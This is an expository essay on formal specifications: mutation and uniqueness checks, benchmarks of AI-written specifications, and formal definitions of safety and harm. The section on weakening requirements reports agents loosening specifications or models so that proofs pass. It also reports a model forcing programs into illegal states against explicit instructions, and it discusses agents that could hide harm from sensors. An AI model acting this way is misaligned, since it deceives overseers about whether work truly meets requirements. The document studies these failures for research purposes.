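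Some mutants verify because the change doesn't affect the output. A surviving mutant is therefore only a hint that the specification is incomplete until someone finds an input for which the mutant and the original program give different outputs. Rejecting every mutant also means little if the mutants are of the wrong kind. *Beyond Postconditions* (2025) counts a specification as complete when the verifier rejects every mutant, so completeness is relative to a particular list of faults. MutDafny had 40 kinds of mutation, but *DafnyCert* (Silva, Amaral and colleagues, 2026) had to add nine more to cover common weaknesses. One of the additions swaps the first two elements of a list, and another replaces the whole program with a default answer.

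Goldweber and colleagues instead mutate the specification. Their tool makes a small change to Φ, giving Φ′, and discards Φ′ if it is equivalent to Φ, weaker than Φ or trivially true. Otherwise, it reruns the old proof against Φ′. Suppose Φ is y ≥ x, the program returns x + 1, and the tool changes ≥ to >. The proof still succeeds, so the program does more than Φ requires. A person then decides whether the (x, y) pairs that Φ allows and Φ′ forbids, here those with y = x, were meant to be legal. The method needs a finished proof, and it can't find a mistake that the program and the specification share.

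With these techniques, Goldweber and colleagues found ten specification bugs across six real verified systems, and the systems' developers confirmed all of them. Five were first found by a much cruder check, a program of about 300 lines that flags postconditions that ignore the input or omit part of the output. Two of those five were in an encryption library from Amazon Web Services. Its specification would have accepted an encryption function that returned a single zero byte for every message. The actual code appeared to be correct, as it did for all five bugs, but the proof would not have stopped a later update from breaking it.

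### Vacuity, uniqueness and equivalence

A specification is vacuous if programs satisfy it trivially, usually because its assumptions can never hold. Goldweber and colleagues mention a verified smart contract (a program that handles money on a blockchain) that was already in use in January 2022, when its owners found that it would let someone spend the same money twice. Part of its specification was vacuous. A simple test for contradictory assumptions is to have the verifier try to prove "false" from them. If it succeeds, the assumptions contradict each other. If it fails, they may still be contradictory, because verifiers miss some proofs. The test also can't detect a precondition that can hold but excludes too many inputs, like x > 0 in the table above.

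Another check is whether Φ determines the output. Silva and colleagues call a specification strong if some input is admissible and every admissible input has exactly one allowed output. The main part of the claim is that

Φ(x, y₁) ∧ Φ(x, y₂) ⇒ y₁ = y₂

for every admissible x. To prove it, their tool calls the program twice on the same input and asks Dafny to show that the two results are equal. Dafny reasons about a call only through the specification, so the code can't help. To show that a specification is weak, the tool looks for a second program that also verifies, together with an input on which the two outputs differ. One specification in their data belongs to a program that counts how many rungs to add to a ladder so that no gap is too large, but it requires only that the answer not be negative. A program that always returns 0 meets it. For a ladder with one rung at height 463 and a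 maximum gap of 1, the original program returns 462.

Silva and colleagues determined whether each of 3,910 specifications was weak in this sense, and 3,323 were. In the part of one benchmark where each file holds a single program, 70.2 per cent of the specifications that an AI system had labelled strong were weak. Human labels were more accurate, with 19 such errors in a set of 218.

A specification that allows only one output isn't necessarily complete. A sorting specification that requires descending order allows only one output, but it is wrong if the user wanted ascending order. Many good specifications allow several outputs, such as "any integer greater than x". For the shared elements above, [4, 5] and [5, 4] are equally good. Lahiri rejected uniqueness of output as a measure for this reason, and because it gives a nearly complete specification the same score as an empty one.

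If a trusted reference specification exists, a verifier can try to prove that the new one is equivalent to it. This is mostly useful for grading AI systems on benchmarks, because a developer who already had a complete reference would not need another specification. If the verifier finds no proof, the two specifications may still be equivalent. For example, Nair and colleagues' tool failed to prove that a specification requiring the result of an addition to equal x + y was equivalent to a reference requiring result − x − y = 0.

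The reference specification can also be wrong. Nair and colleagues describe one for the area of a triangle with base a and height h, in which a misplaced bracket makes the whole condition apply only when a = 0. For a = 2 and h = 3, it accepts an area of 999. The machine-written specification they compared with it correctly required an area of 3, so a grader who trusted the reference would have marked the better specification wrong.

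All of these checks eventually produce a question for a person, and some questions are much more useful than others. A system called TiCoder, which Lahiri describes in *Intent Formalization*, generates several candidate programs, looks for inputs on which they disagree, and asks the user about one of them. It might ask whether the shared elements of 1, 2, 2 and 2, 2, 3 are 2, 2. A user who answers no has decided that repeats don't count, probably without having thought about it before. In a study with 15 professional developers, the share of AI-written programs that they judged correctly rose from 40 to 84 per cent when they used the system, though the study was small and used short benchmark problems. The system can't detect a misreading that all the candidate programs share, because their outputs won't differ.

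### Compressing and decompressing

The main theorem about lean-zip, the AI-written compression library, is that for every file d below a certain size,

decompress(compress(d)) = d

The equation decompress(compress(d)) = d leaves out some of what we want from a compression program. It holds even if both functions return their input unchanged, in which case nothing gets smaller. It also holds if the decompressor crashes on files that the compressor did not produce, or takes a year to finish.

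Adding requirements excludes these programs one after another. The table follows nine faulty pairs of functions, each with a single fault.

| Requirement added | Faulty pairs it newly rejects | Total rejected |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Decompressing a compressed file returns the original | The decompressor drops the last byte; the compressor always writes an empty file | 2 of 9 |
| 2. Compressed files stay within size limits | Both functions change nothing; the compressor writes every byte twice | 4 of 9 |
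| 3. Decompressing any file at all ends in data or an error message | The decompressor crashes on malformed files | 5 of 9 |
| 4. Both functions follow the published file format | The decompressor turns damaged files into empty ones without an error; the pair uses a private format that no other program can read | 7 of 9 |
| 5. Both functions finish within a stated number of steps per byte | The decompressor takes a year | 8 of 9 |

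The second requirement is hard to state. "The compressed file is always shorter" is too strong, because no program can satisfy both it and the first requirement. There are 256ⁿ files of n bytes but fewer shorter files, so if every n-byte file shrank, two of them would have the same compressed version, and the decompressor could return only one of the two. A workable version requires that the compressed file never exceed the original by more than 1 per cent plus 100 bytes, and that a file consisting of one byte repeated at least 1,000 times shrink to at most a tenth of its size.

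The fourth requirement needs a formal description of the file format, a relation Valid(c, d) that holds when c is a legal encoding of d. The compressor must produce a c for which Valid(c, d) holds. The decompressor must return d whenever Valid(c, d) holds, and report an error if no such d exists. Accepting c only if c = compress(d) would be simpler, but it would exclude legal files made by other programs. The third and fifth requirements need a richer model of the system, in which a function can crash and every step is counted.

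The ninth pair still satisfies the specification. It shrinks files that consist of one repeated byte and stores all others uncompressed, which most file formats permit. More clauses about more kinds of file would exclude it, but another program could satisfy those clauses and nothing more. Whether a program "compresses ordinary documents well" depends on which documents people have, so the natural way to check is to measure it on a collection of real files.

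The automatic checks would have found only some of these gaps. The uniqueness check is misleading here because the first requirement fixes the result of compressing and then decompressing, which has to be d, but leaves the compressed file almost entirely open. Mutation with one fault at a time misses the pair of functions that both return their input unchanged. If only the compressor does this, the old decompressor can't read the result and the proof fails, so both functions have to change together to expose the weakness. A fault in the code that handles malformed files leaves the theorem true, so that mutant survives and reveals the missing third requirement. A mutant that is only slower gives the same outputs as the original, so the usual filter discards it as harmless.

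### Short and long specifications

The first requirement fits on one line, and most programmers could say within a minute whether they agree with it. The format description is far longer, and a reviewer could easily miss a mistake in it. According to Goldweber and colleagues, developers of verified systems often defend manual review by arguing that specifications are much smaller than the code and proofs. Their findings suggest that manual review works less well as specifications grow. Four of the five bugs found by the crude check involved outputs with many fields, where the specifications set conditions for some fields but not others.

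In *Specifications for Humans, Agents, and Tooling*, Marron (2026) builds up a specification for a payment function step by step. The first version gives only the types of the amount and the two accounts. Marron then requires the amount to be positive and at most 100 dollars, replaces the fixed limit with one the user sets, restricts which accounts the function may touch, and finally allows larger payments if a log shows that the user approved that payee and that amount. He labels the last version complete but concedes in a footnote that it still allows double payment.

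At the extreme, a specification repeats the program. Proofs and Intuitions' *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Property-Based Testing for Validating Formal Specifications* gives the example of defining a sorted list as whatever merge sort returns. This definition fully determines the output, but any mistake in the algorithm becomes part of the specification, and a reviewer has to read the algorithm to find it.

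Some techniques let a specification cover more while staying readable. Lahiri points out that one well-chosen invariant for a whole module can replace hundreds of specifications for single functions. Marron adds examples to the formal conditions. If the postcondition for sorting mentions only order, a reader, or an AI system writing the code, can see from the single example 3, 1, 2 → 1, 2, 3 that the contents must stay the same.

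A developer can also prove a short theorem from the long specification and show reviewers the theorem. In the compression example, the first requirement follows from the fourth, because the compressor produces a c for which Valid(c, d) holds, and the decompressor returns d for every such c. The proof also tests the format description. If the description allowed one file to stand for two different originals, no decompressor could return both, so the attempt to verify a decompressor would fail. A description with two bytes in the wrong order would pass, because the compressor and the decompressor would share the error. To find that mistake, someone has to check a file made by another program against Valid.

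## Can AI systems write the specifications?

Someone has to write a specification before anyone can check it. Writing it used to be the smaller part of the work because proofs took much longer. In *finding bugs that frontier models miss*, the blockchain developer Category Labs describes a Rocq proof that every accepted transaction can pay its fees. The proof took four person-weeks in July 2025, when the engineers still wrote such proofs by hand, and they would not be surprised if AI agents could now do over 95 per cent of that work. In September 2026, Claude turned the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem into 13 million lines of Lean in 11 days, according to TechRadar's *Anthropic 'formalizes' Fermat's Last Theorem like never before using Claude*. In November, a mathematician at Anthropic released a claimed proof of the Riemann hypothesis in 17 million lines of Lean. Other mathematicians had yet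 to assess it when Associated Press' *Anthropic worker claims to have solved a Holy Grail of math problems* (2026) appeared.

Nobody can read 17 million lines of proof, but that isn't necessary if the checker is sound. People still have to read the theorem itself. A famous conjecture is short, and mathematicians agreed on its wording long ago, but for a new program, someone has to write the statement first.

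### Specifications taken from fuzz tests

In October 2026 Anthropic and Theorem, a company that specialises in program verification, published work that started from requirements already present in existing tests. Smith (2026), in *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs to Verify 123 Open Source*, reports that the 123 libraries came from OSS-Fuzz, Google's project for fuzzing open-source software. A fuzz test is the short piece of code that passes a fuzzer's inputs to a library. Since the fuzzer reports any crash, the test implies a requirement that can be made formal. For every input b that satisfies the stated conditions P,

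P(b) ⇒ running the test on b does not crash

According to RBC-Ukraine's *Скрытые ошибки в ПО*, citing Interesting Engineering, Claude turned the fuzz tests into specifications and proved them for 239 entry points, the places where outside data enters a library. The proofs cover compiled RISC-V machine code, so a compiler bug cannot invalidate them. Rocq checked every proof.

The work uncovered hundreds of bugs that ordinary testing had missed. In one library, a counter could fall below zero during decompression and cause a write outside the permitted memory. A bug in an image decoder appeared only with about 64 megabytes of input and more than 2 gigabytes of memory, and fuzzers rarely try inputs that large because small ones run faster. The work also found a vulnerability in libexpat, a popular library for reading XML files. Claude repaired bugs that it found and wrote new proofs for the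 repaired programs.

Anthropic stresses that verified software can still contain errors, since each proof holds only for the stated properties, inputs and assumptions. The programs were single-threaded, had all their libraries built in, and ran in a model of Linux. Most phones and personal computers use other kinds of processor, so they don't run the verified machine code.

"Does not crash" is also an unusually convenient requirement. It means the same thing for an image decoder and an XML parser, so a reviewer who has understood it once can apply it to all 239 proofs. But it doesn't specify what either program should do, so a decoder that turned every photograph into a black square would still meet it.

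### Contest problems

A formal specification usually starts from a description in ordinary language. VERINA and CLEVER, two benchmarks from 2025, test whether AI systems can turn such descriptions into Lean specifications. Both are small, with 189 and 161 problems respectively, because experts had to write a reference specification for each problem. CLEVER requires a proof that the AI system's specification is equivalent to the reference, while VERINA falls back on test cases when no proof is found.

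Agarwal, Neamtu and colleagues (2026), in *Verus-SpecGym*, found a way to grade specifications without references. They took 581 problems from Codeforces, a site for programming contests, and asked AI agents to write a precondition and a postcondition for each in Verus, a verifier for the language Rust. They also made the specifications executable, so that a computer can run them on hidden test cases. One of their illustrations is the task of finding the first position of a number k in a sorted list, or returning −1 if k is absent. Positions count from 0. Each of four kinds of test catches a different mistake:

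- The precondition must accept the valid list 10, 20, 20, 20, 30. It fails if it requires every number to be larger than the one before.
- The precondition must reject the unsorted list 3, 2, 3. It fails if it checks only the length.
- For the first list and k = 24, the postcondition must accept −1. It fails if it covers only numbers that are present.
- For the first list and k = 20, the postcondition must reject 3. The number at position 3 is 20, but the first 20 is at position 1.

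Wrong outputs are usually hard to collect, because invented ones tend to be too obviously wrong. Codeforces has a good supply because contestants can "hack" each other's programs by submitting inputs designed to break them. The resulting wrong answers come from real programs that had passed the official tests. Each problem had 234 test cases on average, and a specification had to pass all of them.

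Gemini 3.1 Pro got 77.8 per cent of the specifications right, GPT-5.3-Codex 57.8 per cent and Claude Opus 4.6 51.1 per cent. Three open models got between 21.5 and 25.5 per cent. The agents left out guarantees about the inputs that were given in the problem, accepted answers that were not optimal, and rejected correct answers because a formula had become too complicated. They could often solve the problems they had specified wrongly. Agarwal and colleagues found that GPT-5.3-Codex could write a correct Python program for 153 of 187 such problems. One likely reason is that a program only has to produce one acceptable output for each input, while a specification also has to exclude all the unacceptable ones.

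Six months later, Wang, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *AuXSpec*, tested newer models on specifications in Lean. Because a computer can't run every Lean postcondition on a test, their format pairs the readable postcondition D with an executable version E, together with a theorem that for every valid input x and every output y,

D(x, y) ⇔ E(x, y)

Once Lean has checked this theorem, any test result for E also holds for D. A specification counts as a success if it compiles, passes the tests, and AI judges agree that it captures the problem and doesn't merely repeat an algorithm. On 300 new problems, Claude Opus 5 succeeded on the first attempt 57.7 per cent of the time. Wang and colleagues also used the test results as a reward to train Qwen3.8-27B, a fairly small open model, and its success rate rose from 4.5 to 65.7 per cent.

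The trained model had practised on this format and these grading criteria, so the comparison favours it. VERINA, with its own references and grading, is a fairer test. These are the latest scores there, in per cent:

| Model | First attempt | Within four attempts | First attempt, with test cases in the prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B before training | 7.2 | 21.9 | 28.8 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 42.1 | 73.5 | 85.1 |
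| Claude Opus 5 | 77.8 | 89.9 | 86.2 |
| Qwen3.8-27B after training | 84.5 | 90.5 | 91.9 |

The best earlier open model for this task scored 47.6 per cent on the first attempt. The last column suggests that many of the remaining errors come from the description. Seeing a few test cases doubled GPT-5.6 Sol's score, presumably because they settled points that the description had left open.

Two of the researchers reviewed 100 specifications that had passed the tests and the judges, and found errors in ten, all in the part that defines which inputs are valid.

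### Bug reports

Contest organisers word their problems carefully so that thousands of strangers will agree on the right answers, but software users seldom take such care when they report a bug. In *SWE-Proof*, Ma, Mikek and colleagues (2026) built formal specifications for the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark drawn from real open-source Python projects. In each task, an AI agent reads a bug report or request, called an issue, and changes the project's code. The issue counts as resolved if the changed code passes tests the agent has not seen.

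One issue concerned Matplotlib, a library for drawing charts, which cut off the top of some histograms because it calculated the limits of the chart from a simplified set of points. The specification says that the limits must form the smallest box around all the points. For a non-empty list V of points, the result (x₁, x₂, y₁, y₂) must satisfy

x₁ ≤ x ≤ x₂ and y₁ ≤ y ≤ y₂ for every point (x, y) in V

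and at least one point must lie on each side of the box. Without this last condition, a program could return a box a thousand times too large.

Verifying a whole project would be too much work, so Ma and colleagues modelled only the code that changes. For each unchanged function that this code calls, they wrote an axiom (an assumption about what the function does) and tested it against the real function on many inputs. They accepted a specification only if the corrected code met it and the original faulty code did not. AI auditors also tried to find correct programs the specification would reject and incorrect ones it would accept. The guarantee still depends on the axioms being true and on the formal version matching the Python code, and Ma and colleagues could not prove either.

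They then gave the issues to Claude Opus 4.8 under different conditions. The ranges in the table cover three verification tools. "Structured English" is a standard format for writing requirements in ordinary words.

| What the agent worked from | Resolved (%) | Resolved and passed a second check (%) | Second check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Issue only | 85.0 | 58.2 | AI auditors |
| Issue and the location of the fix | 88.2 | not measured | none |
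| Its own formal specification | 83.8–85.6 | 84.0–85.4 | Verifier, using the agent's specification |
| Its own structured English | 84.2 | 57.2 | AI auditors |
| A correct formal specification | 94.0–96.2 | 93.6–95.0 | Verifier, using the correct specification |
| Correct structured English | 97.8 | 80.0 | AI auditors |

Giving an agent a correct formal specification raised the share of issues it resolved from 85.0 per cent to between 94.0 and 96.2 per cent. Part of the gain came from learning where to make the change, which added 3.2 points on its own. Structured English helped slightly more than formal notation, so the agent evidently benefited from the information in the specification rather than the notation.

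Some of this information may not have been in the issue. The agents that wrote the correct specifications had seen the official fix and the hidden tests. Ma and colleagues screened the specifications for hints about the fix, but tests sometimes check behaviour that the issue never mentions. *SpecGuard* (2026), an analysis of 349 SWE-bench tasks, lists this as the first obstacle to turning an issue into a specification. An agent that has read only the issue can't specify behaviour that the issue leaves out, so the rise to 95 per cent probably overstates what better specification writing could achieve.

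Formality might matter at the second check. The auditors looked for inputs on which the agent's change and the official fix behave differently, and they overturned 134 of the 425 successful changes made from the issue alone. That is nearly a third of those changes, or about a quarter of all 500 tasks. Changes made from a correct formal specification almost always passed their second check, but that check used a verifier, which accepts any behaviour the specification permits. The auditors could object to any difference from the official fix, including one that no user would mind.

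Agents that wrote their own formal specifications did no better than agents given only the issue. They nearly always proved their programs correct, so difficulty with the proofs doesn't explain the result. In a separate experiment, AI auditors judged the specifications and passed 46.0 to 61.4 per cent, depending on the tool. The most common fault, found in 42.5 per cent of cases on average, was that the specification covered too few of the functions that the fix had to change. The requirements on the functions it did cover were less often too strong (13.1 per cent) or too weak (3.9 per cent). Even among resolved issues, about half of the specifications failed the audit, which suggests that the agents often fixed the bug without much help from their specifications.

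### Specifications recovered from running systems

An existing system's code contains a great deal of information about what its developers wanted. *Specula* (Cheng, Su et al., 2026) directs AI agents to read a system's code, documentation and bug reports, then write a model of the system and a set of invariants in TLA+, a language for modelling systems as states and steps. A model checker then searches the states that the model can reach, up to some limit, for violations of the invariants. This finds bugs but does not prove their absence.

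Without extra guidance, the agents made up steps that the code can't take, oversimplified what happens when several processes run at once, and copied standard models from their training data. They also assumed textbook requirements that the developers had deliberately given up. For example, the usual protocol for copying a database between servers counts an entry as committed only after most servers have stored it permanently. MongoDB, a widely used database, can be set to report an entry as committed when most servers hold it in memory, because this is faster. Checking MongoDB against the textbook invariant would therefore produce a false bug report.

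Specula compares the model with recordings of the running system, and if the model doesn't allow a recorded run, an agent has to repair it. The easiest repair is to make the model more permissive. An agent repairing a model of Kudu, another storage system, let a server overwrite the end of its log whenever a message arrived. The model then allowed the recorded run, but it also allowed a delayed message to erase entries the server had already committed.

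The tool prevents such repairs by checking the model against both the recordings and the invariants. A model that permits everything would fit every recording, but the model checker would find states that violate the invariants, while a model that permits nothing would have no violations but would not fit the recordings. When a violation remains, an agent must reproduce it in the real program with a test that does not put the program directly into an illegal state. If the attempt fails, the agent goes back to the model or the invariant, and it needs evidence from the code or documentation to change an invariant.

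All 48 systems that Cheng and colleagues examined needed repairs to the model, and 36 needed changes to the invariants. Specula found 249 bugs, of which 207 were new. The researchers reported 89, and developers have so far confirmed 68 and fixed 24. One bug was a deadlock that had been in a library of the GCC compiler for at least five years. On five of the systems, Specula found 62 bugs, while the AI model it uses found 2 on its own and 3 with the standard TLA+ tools. A typical system took under four hours and cost 57 dollars, whereas the researchers had once spent months writing such specifications by hand.

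The approach works best when the code is inconsistent with itself or with its documentation, such as when one of two similar functions omits a step. The agents are unlikely to find a requirement that the developers never thought of, because it isn't in the material the agents read.

### Passing by weakening the requirement

The agent that loosened the Kudu model had discovered a problem that affects any system that writes both a program and its specification. Suppose a program S has precondition P and postcondition Φ. The verifier has to prove, for every x,

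P(x) ⇒ Φ(x, S(x))

If Φ is replaced with a weaker condition Φ′, one that holds whenever Φ does, any program that met the old specification also meets the new one. The same is true if a stricter P′ replaces P, because the program then has fewer inputs to handle. These changes can make a failed proof succeed but can't make a successful one fail.

An agent asked to find the first position of k might write a program that finds some position of k, but not necessarily the first, so the proof fails. The agent can correct the program or delete the word "first" from the specification, and the verifier will accept either change. If the only goal is a finished proof, the deletion is less work. An agent that keeps revising both the program and the specification until the verifier accepts them will tend to drift towards weaker requirements, even if it intends no deception, because weakening a requirement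 always helps the proof succeed.

*claimcheck* (Amster, Baker and colleagues, 2026) collects 3,234 requirements in ordinary language, each with a formal counterpart and a label, to measure how often formal statements differ from what people asked for.

It is hard to tell how often agents weaken requirements to get a pass. In SWE-Proof, a specification that leaves out a function looks the same whether the agent overlooked the function or avoided it. Specula offers clearer evidence of cheating, but in reproducing bugs rather than writing requirements. With Claude Sonnet 4.6, a weaker model, 39 false bugs reached the stage where an agent had to reproduce them. In 33 cases the agent failed and concluded that the bug was not real. In the other six it forced the program into an illegal state, which its instructions explicitly forbade. Cheng and colleagues saw no such violations with Claude Opus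 4.8.

Asking a model to review its own work catches only some of its errors. Agarwal and colleagues gave GPT-5.3-Codex 191 of its own specifications that had each failed a test, and it judged 49 of them correct.

### Keeping the requirement fixed

One remedy is to have someone else write the specification and to prevent the program's author from changing it. In SWE-Proof, agents resolved 8.6 to 11.0 percentage points more of the issues with a verified program when they did not write the specification themselves. This is the most direct evidence for using separate authors, but those who wrote the specifications had seen the correct solution, which nobody has when a project begins.

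Wang and colleagues fix the test cases before anyone writes a specification, and they lock each part of the specification once it has passed, so a later repair can change only the part that failed. Only 34.8 per cent of their problems passed every stage at the first attempt. Most of the specifications therefore went through repairs, which might have loosened them without these restrictions.

Separate versions of a specification can still share a mistake. Wang and colleagues found that in nine of 300 problems, the readable postcondition and its executable version contained the same misunderstanding. The theorem that the two agree was still true in each case. Independent versions are harder to compare. SpecGuard's pipeline formalises an issue and its tests separately and then tries to connect them. In an audit of 99 wrong verdicts, 69 per cent came from the connecting step, and 20 per cent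 from specifications that were wrong or too narrow.

Hidden tests make it harder for an agent to fit a specification to the cases it can see. They are much more effective if they include wrong answers, because a specification that accepts everything passes any test that only requires acceptance. In Verus-SpecGym, GPT-5.3-Codex scored 76.6 per cent when its specifications only had to accept valid inputs and correct outputs, but 57.8 per cent when they also had to reject invalid inputs and wrong outputs. Contest sites have thousands of people looking for such cases. An ordinary software project has tests of what its program should do, but rarely a collection of plausible wrong answers.

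Careful expert review can catch errors that tests and AI judges miss, at least in specifications of contest problems. One of Wang's colleagues read all 300 problems in their test set after the problems had passed every automatic check, and found errors in 21. The reviewer missed one more, which the researchers found when they tried to prove the program correct.

Review works best when everything depends on one short top-level statement. For Fermat's Last Theorem, a tool confirmed that the final theorem matched the one already in mathlib, according to Mereja's *AI machine-checks Fermat’s Last Theorem after 11 days in Lean*, so nobody had to check the wording of the tens of thousands of intermediate results. The requirement that a library not crash is nearly as easy to review. Specifications for a bug report are harder to review because the fix can involve several functions in different files,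 each with its own conditions. Ma and colleagues concluded that they could not check all 500 of their formal packages by hand. They inspected some, found those correct, and relied on automatic checks and AI auditors for the rest.

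## What could "safe" mean in a formal specification for an AI system?

"Is safe" has no standard meaning for AI systems, unlike "does not crash". Researchers have proposed several formal definitions, and each requires people to supply something, such as a list of forbidden states or a judgement about what would have happened if the system had done nothing. According to *The Missing Layer* (2026), turning human intent into machine-checkable specifications is not yet a recognisable engineering discipline.

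### Pedestrians and pixels

Suppose a self-driving car uses a neural network to detect pedestrians in camera images. The network's specification ought to require the label "pedestrian" exactly when the image shows a pedestrian. But an image is a grid of numbers, and nobody knows a formula over those numbers that is true when a pedestrian is present and false otherwise. If engineers had one, they could use it instead of the network. Seshia and colleagues conclude that specifications for learned components are hard to write and may sometimes be impossible.

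Engineers can state one useful property, local robustness, without defining a pedestrian. If f(x) is the label for image x, the network is locally robust at x when

f(x′) = f(x) for every x′ with ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ ε

Here ‖x′ − x‖ is the distance between the two images, for example the largest change in any one pixel. The user has to supply the image x, the measure of distance and the limit ε. The definition excludes a well-known failure in which a change too small for people to notice changes the label. But it doesn't require the label to be right, so a network that labels every image "empty road" is robust everywhere. The definition can even force a mistake, because in thick fog an image with a pedestrian and one without may differ by less than ε in every pixel, and a robust network must then give both the same label.

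Seshia and colleagues therefore place the requirement on the whole vehicle. If d(t) is the distance from the car to the nearest object at time t, and D is the minimum distance, then

d(t) ≥ D whenever the car is moving

Engineers can measure this distance with separate instruments, and the formula includes neither pixels nor the network. For testing the network, Seshia and colleagues think a rough specification inferred from examples could be enough. They also recommend requirements that yield a number as well as a yes or no, because learning systems train on losses and rewards. For example, the smallest value of d(t) − D during a trip distinguishes a near miss from a comfortable margin. Φ is now easy to write, but proving that the system satisfies it is harder, because the proof has to cover the brakes, the road and a network whose own behaviour nobody has specified.

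### Forbidden states

Minimum distance is a special case of a more general definition. Let s(t) be the state of the world model at time t, and B a set of forbidden states. The system is safe if

s(t) ∉ B for every t

This is a safety property in the technical sense, so engineers can try to prove it with an invariant. They need a world model and the set B. The definition works well when people agree on what must not happen and can measure it, but a car that never leaves its garage satisfies it too. Adding a set of goal states G gives a reach-avoid property:

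s(T) ∈ G for some T, and s(t) ∉ B for every t ≤ T

A car that stays in the garage now fails the specification because it never arrives. Ammann suggests this combination in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, a defence of proposals to check an AI system's outputs against a safety specification and a world model. Ammann also describes a variant that is easier to verify, in which an advanced controller runs the system while a more cautious one stands by. The advanced controller only has to keep the system in states from which the cautious one can recover.

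Forbidden states are less helpful when every available action leads to one. *A Causal Analysis of Harm* (Beckers, Chockler and Halpern, 2022) describes an autonomous car on a highway that will hit a stationary car in 8 seconds, while its driver would need up to 10 seconds to take over. The car steers into the safety fence, which injures the driver much less severely than the collision would have. If B contains every injury to the driver, hitting the fence and hitting the stationary car both violate the specification, which doesn't distinguish between them.

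### A bound on the probability of harm

Most systems that act in the world carry some risk, so a more realistic requirement limits how likely harm may be. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024), in *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, treat harm as a yes-or-no event H. A guardrail would allow an action a in state s only if

P(H = 1 | s, a) ≤ δ

In a simple case, one can calculate this probability by adding up over the possible next states s′:

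P(H = 1 | s, a) = Σ P(s′ | s, a) × P(H = 1 | s′)

If an action leads to a collision once in 1,000 times, and half of those collisions injure someone, the probability of injury is 0.0005. The formula needs a model of what happens next, a definition of harm (H) and a threshold δ. Because nobody knows exactly which model is right, Bengio and colleagues base the estimate on a cautious one that is plausible given the data but predicts a lot of harm. They prove that the cautious estimate is at least as high as the true risk if there is enough data and the true model is among the candidates.

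H can be almost anything. It can be defined in ordinary language, with doubts about the wording treated as another source of uncertainty. It can also be very concrete. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) contains a worked safety case for a company's coding agent, in which unacceptable harm means a loss of more than 10 million dollars, any death, or more than one casualty over the lifetime of the products built with the agent. The case allots harms from human malice a probability of less than 1 in 20,000.

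An agent might also tamper with the evidence of harm. If a sensor reading determines whether H has occurred, the agent may find states in which people are harmed but the reading stays normal. Bengio and colleagues include this possibility in their framework by separating the harm variable from the rest of the state.

A simple bound also ignores risks that exist anyway. A 20 per cent risk of death is appalling for a headache pill, but an improvement for a patient who would otherwise have a 50 per cent risk. Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, therefore compare the risk of releasing an AI system's answer with the risk of withholding it. If these two probabilities of harm are p and q, their guardrail withholds the answer when

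log(p / (1 − p)) − log(q / (1 − q)) > α

An increase in risk from 20 to 21 per cent gives a difference of 0.06, while an increase from 0.1 to 1.1 per cent gives 2.4. The rule is therefore much stricter when the initial risk is low.

### Two treatments with the same recovery rate

A comparison of overall risks doesn't show which people an action harms. *Counterfactual harm* (Richens, Beard and Thompson, 2022) illustrates this with a disease that kills half of all untreated patients. Treatment 1 cures 60 per cent of patients and has no effect on the other 40 per cent, half of whom recover anyway. Treatment 2 cures 80 per cent and kills 20 per cent. The table shows the results for 1,000 patients, assuming that a treatment's effect doesn't depend on whether the patient would have recovered without it.

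| | No treatment | Treatment 1 | Treatment 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recover | 500 | 800 | 800 |
| Die, and would have died untreated | 500 | 200 | 100 |
| Die, but would have lived untreated | 0 | 0 | 100 |

Richens and colleagues write that doctors systematically prefer treatment 1, because it never kills anyone who would have lived. Recovery rates can't express this preference. Their own definition compares the actual outcome y with the outcomes y′ that a default action ā might have produced. Here the default is no treatment. For an action a in context x,

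h(a, x, y) = Σ P(y′ | a, x, y) × max{0, U(ā, x, y′) − U(a, x, y)}

P is the probability that the default action would have led to y′, given what actually happened. U measures how good an outcome is for the patient. Because of the max, only outcomes better than the actual one count. If U is 1 for recovery and 0 for death, the expected harm is the probability that a patient dies but would have lived untreated. It is 0 for treatment 1 and 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.1 for treatment 2.

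Reversing the subtraction gives the expected benefit, which is 0.3 for treatment 1 and 0.4 for treatment 2. Richens and colleagues prove that benefit minus harm always equals the gain in average utility over the default. That gain is 0.3 for both treatments (0.3 − 0 and 0.4 − 0.1), so a system that maximises average utility is indifferent between them. Richens and colleagues propose maximising U − λh instead, where λ is the extra weight on harm. Treatment 1 then scores 0.8 and treatment 2 scores 0.8 − 0.1λ, so any positive λ favours treatment 1. The rule still allows trade-offs. If treatment 2 cured 90 per cent and killed 10 per cent, it would score 0.9 − 0.05λ and beat treatment 1 for any λ below 2.

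Avoiding harm is different from avoiding risk. In another of their examples, Alice has invested 80 dollars and expects an average return of 100 dollars, with wide random variation. Her AI assistant can scale the investment by a factor of up to 20, make a trade that adds a guaranteed 10 dollars, or cancel the investment and return the 80 dollars. An assistant that maximises the average return multiplies the investment by 20, which would turn a loss of 100 dollars into one of 2,000. An assistant that penalises variation never makes the trade, because it can reduce variation by shrinking or cancelling the investment but not by trading. An assistant that penalises harm never lowers Alice's expected return, because it distinguishes losses it causes from losses the market would have caused anyway.

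A simpler repair, scoring a death after treatment 2 as worse than a death after treatment 1, works for the numbers above. But Richens and colleagues prove that, under mild conditions, any score based only on the action, the context and the outcome will favour needlessly harmful actions after some change in the environment. The theorem does not show that such a change is likely.

The drawback of their definition is that it needs a causal model, since nobody can observe the same patient both with and without treatment. A trial that counted survivors would find 50 per cent without treatment and 80 per cent with either treatment. These figures are compatible with any expected harm from 0 to 0.2, so the trial couldn't tell the treatments apart. Sawant and Stensrud (2025), in *Counterfactual Harm*, raise this objection and add a stranger one. They imagine three ways to manage latent tuberculosis,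 with outcomes ranked from 1 (worst) to 6 (best):

| Outcome | No treatment | Strong antibiotics | Weak antibiotics |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Death within a year | 1/6 | 0 | 0 |
| 2. Tuberculosis resistant to strong antibiotics | 0 | 1/2 | 0 |
| 3. Tuberculosis resistant to weak antibiotics | 0 | 0 | 5/6 |
| 4. Latent tuberculosis | 5/6 | 0 | 0 |
| 5. Cure with side effects | 0 | 1/2 | 0 |
| 6. Cure without side effects | 0 | 0 | 1/6 |

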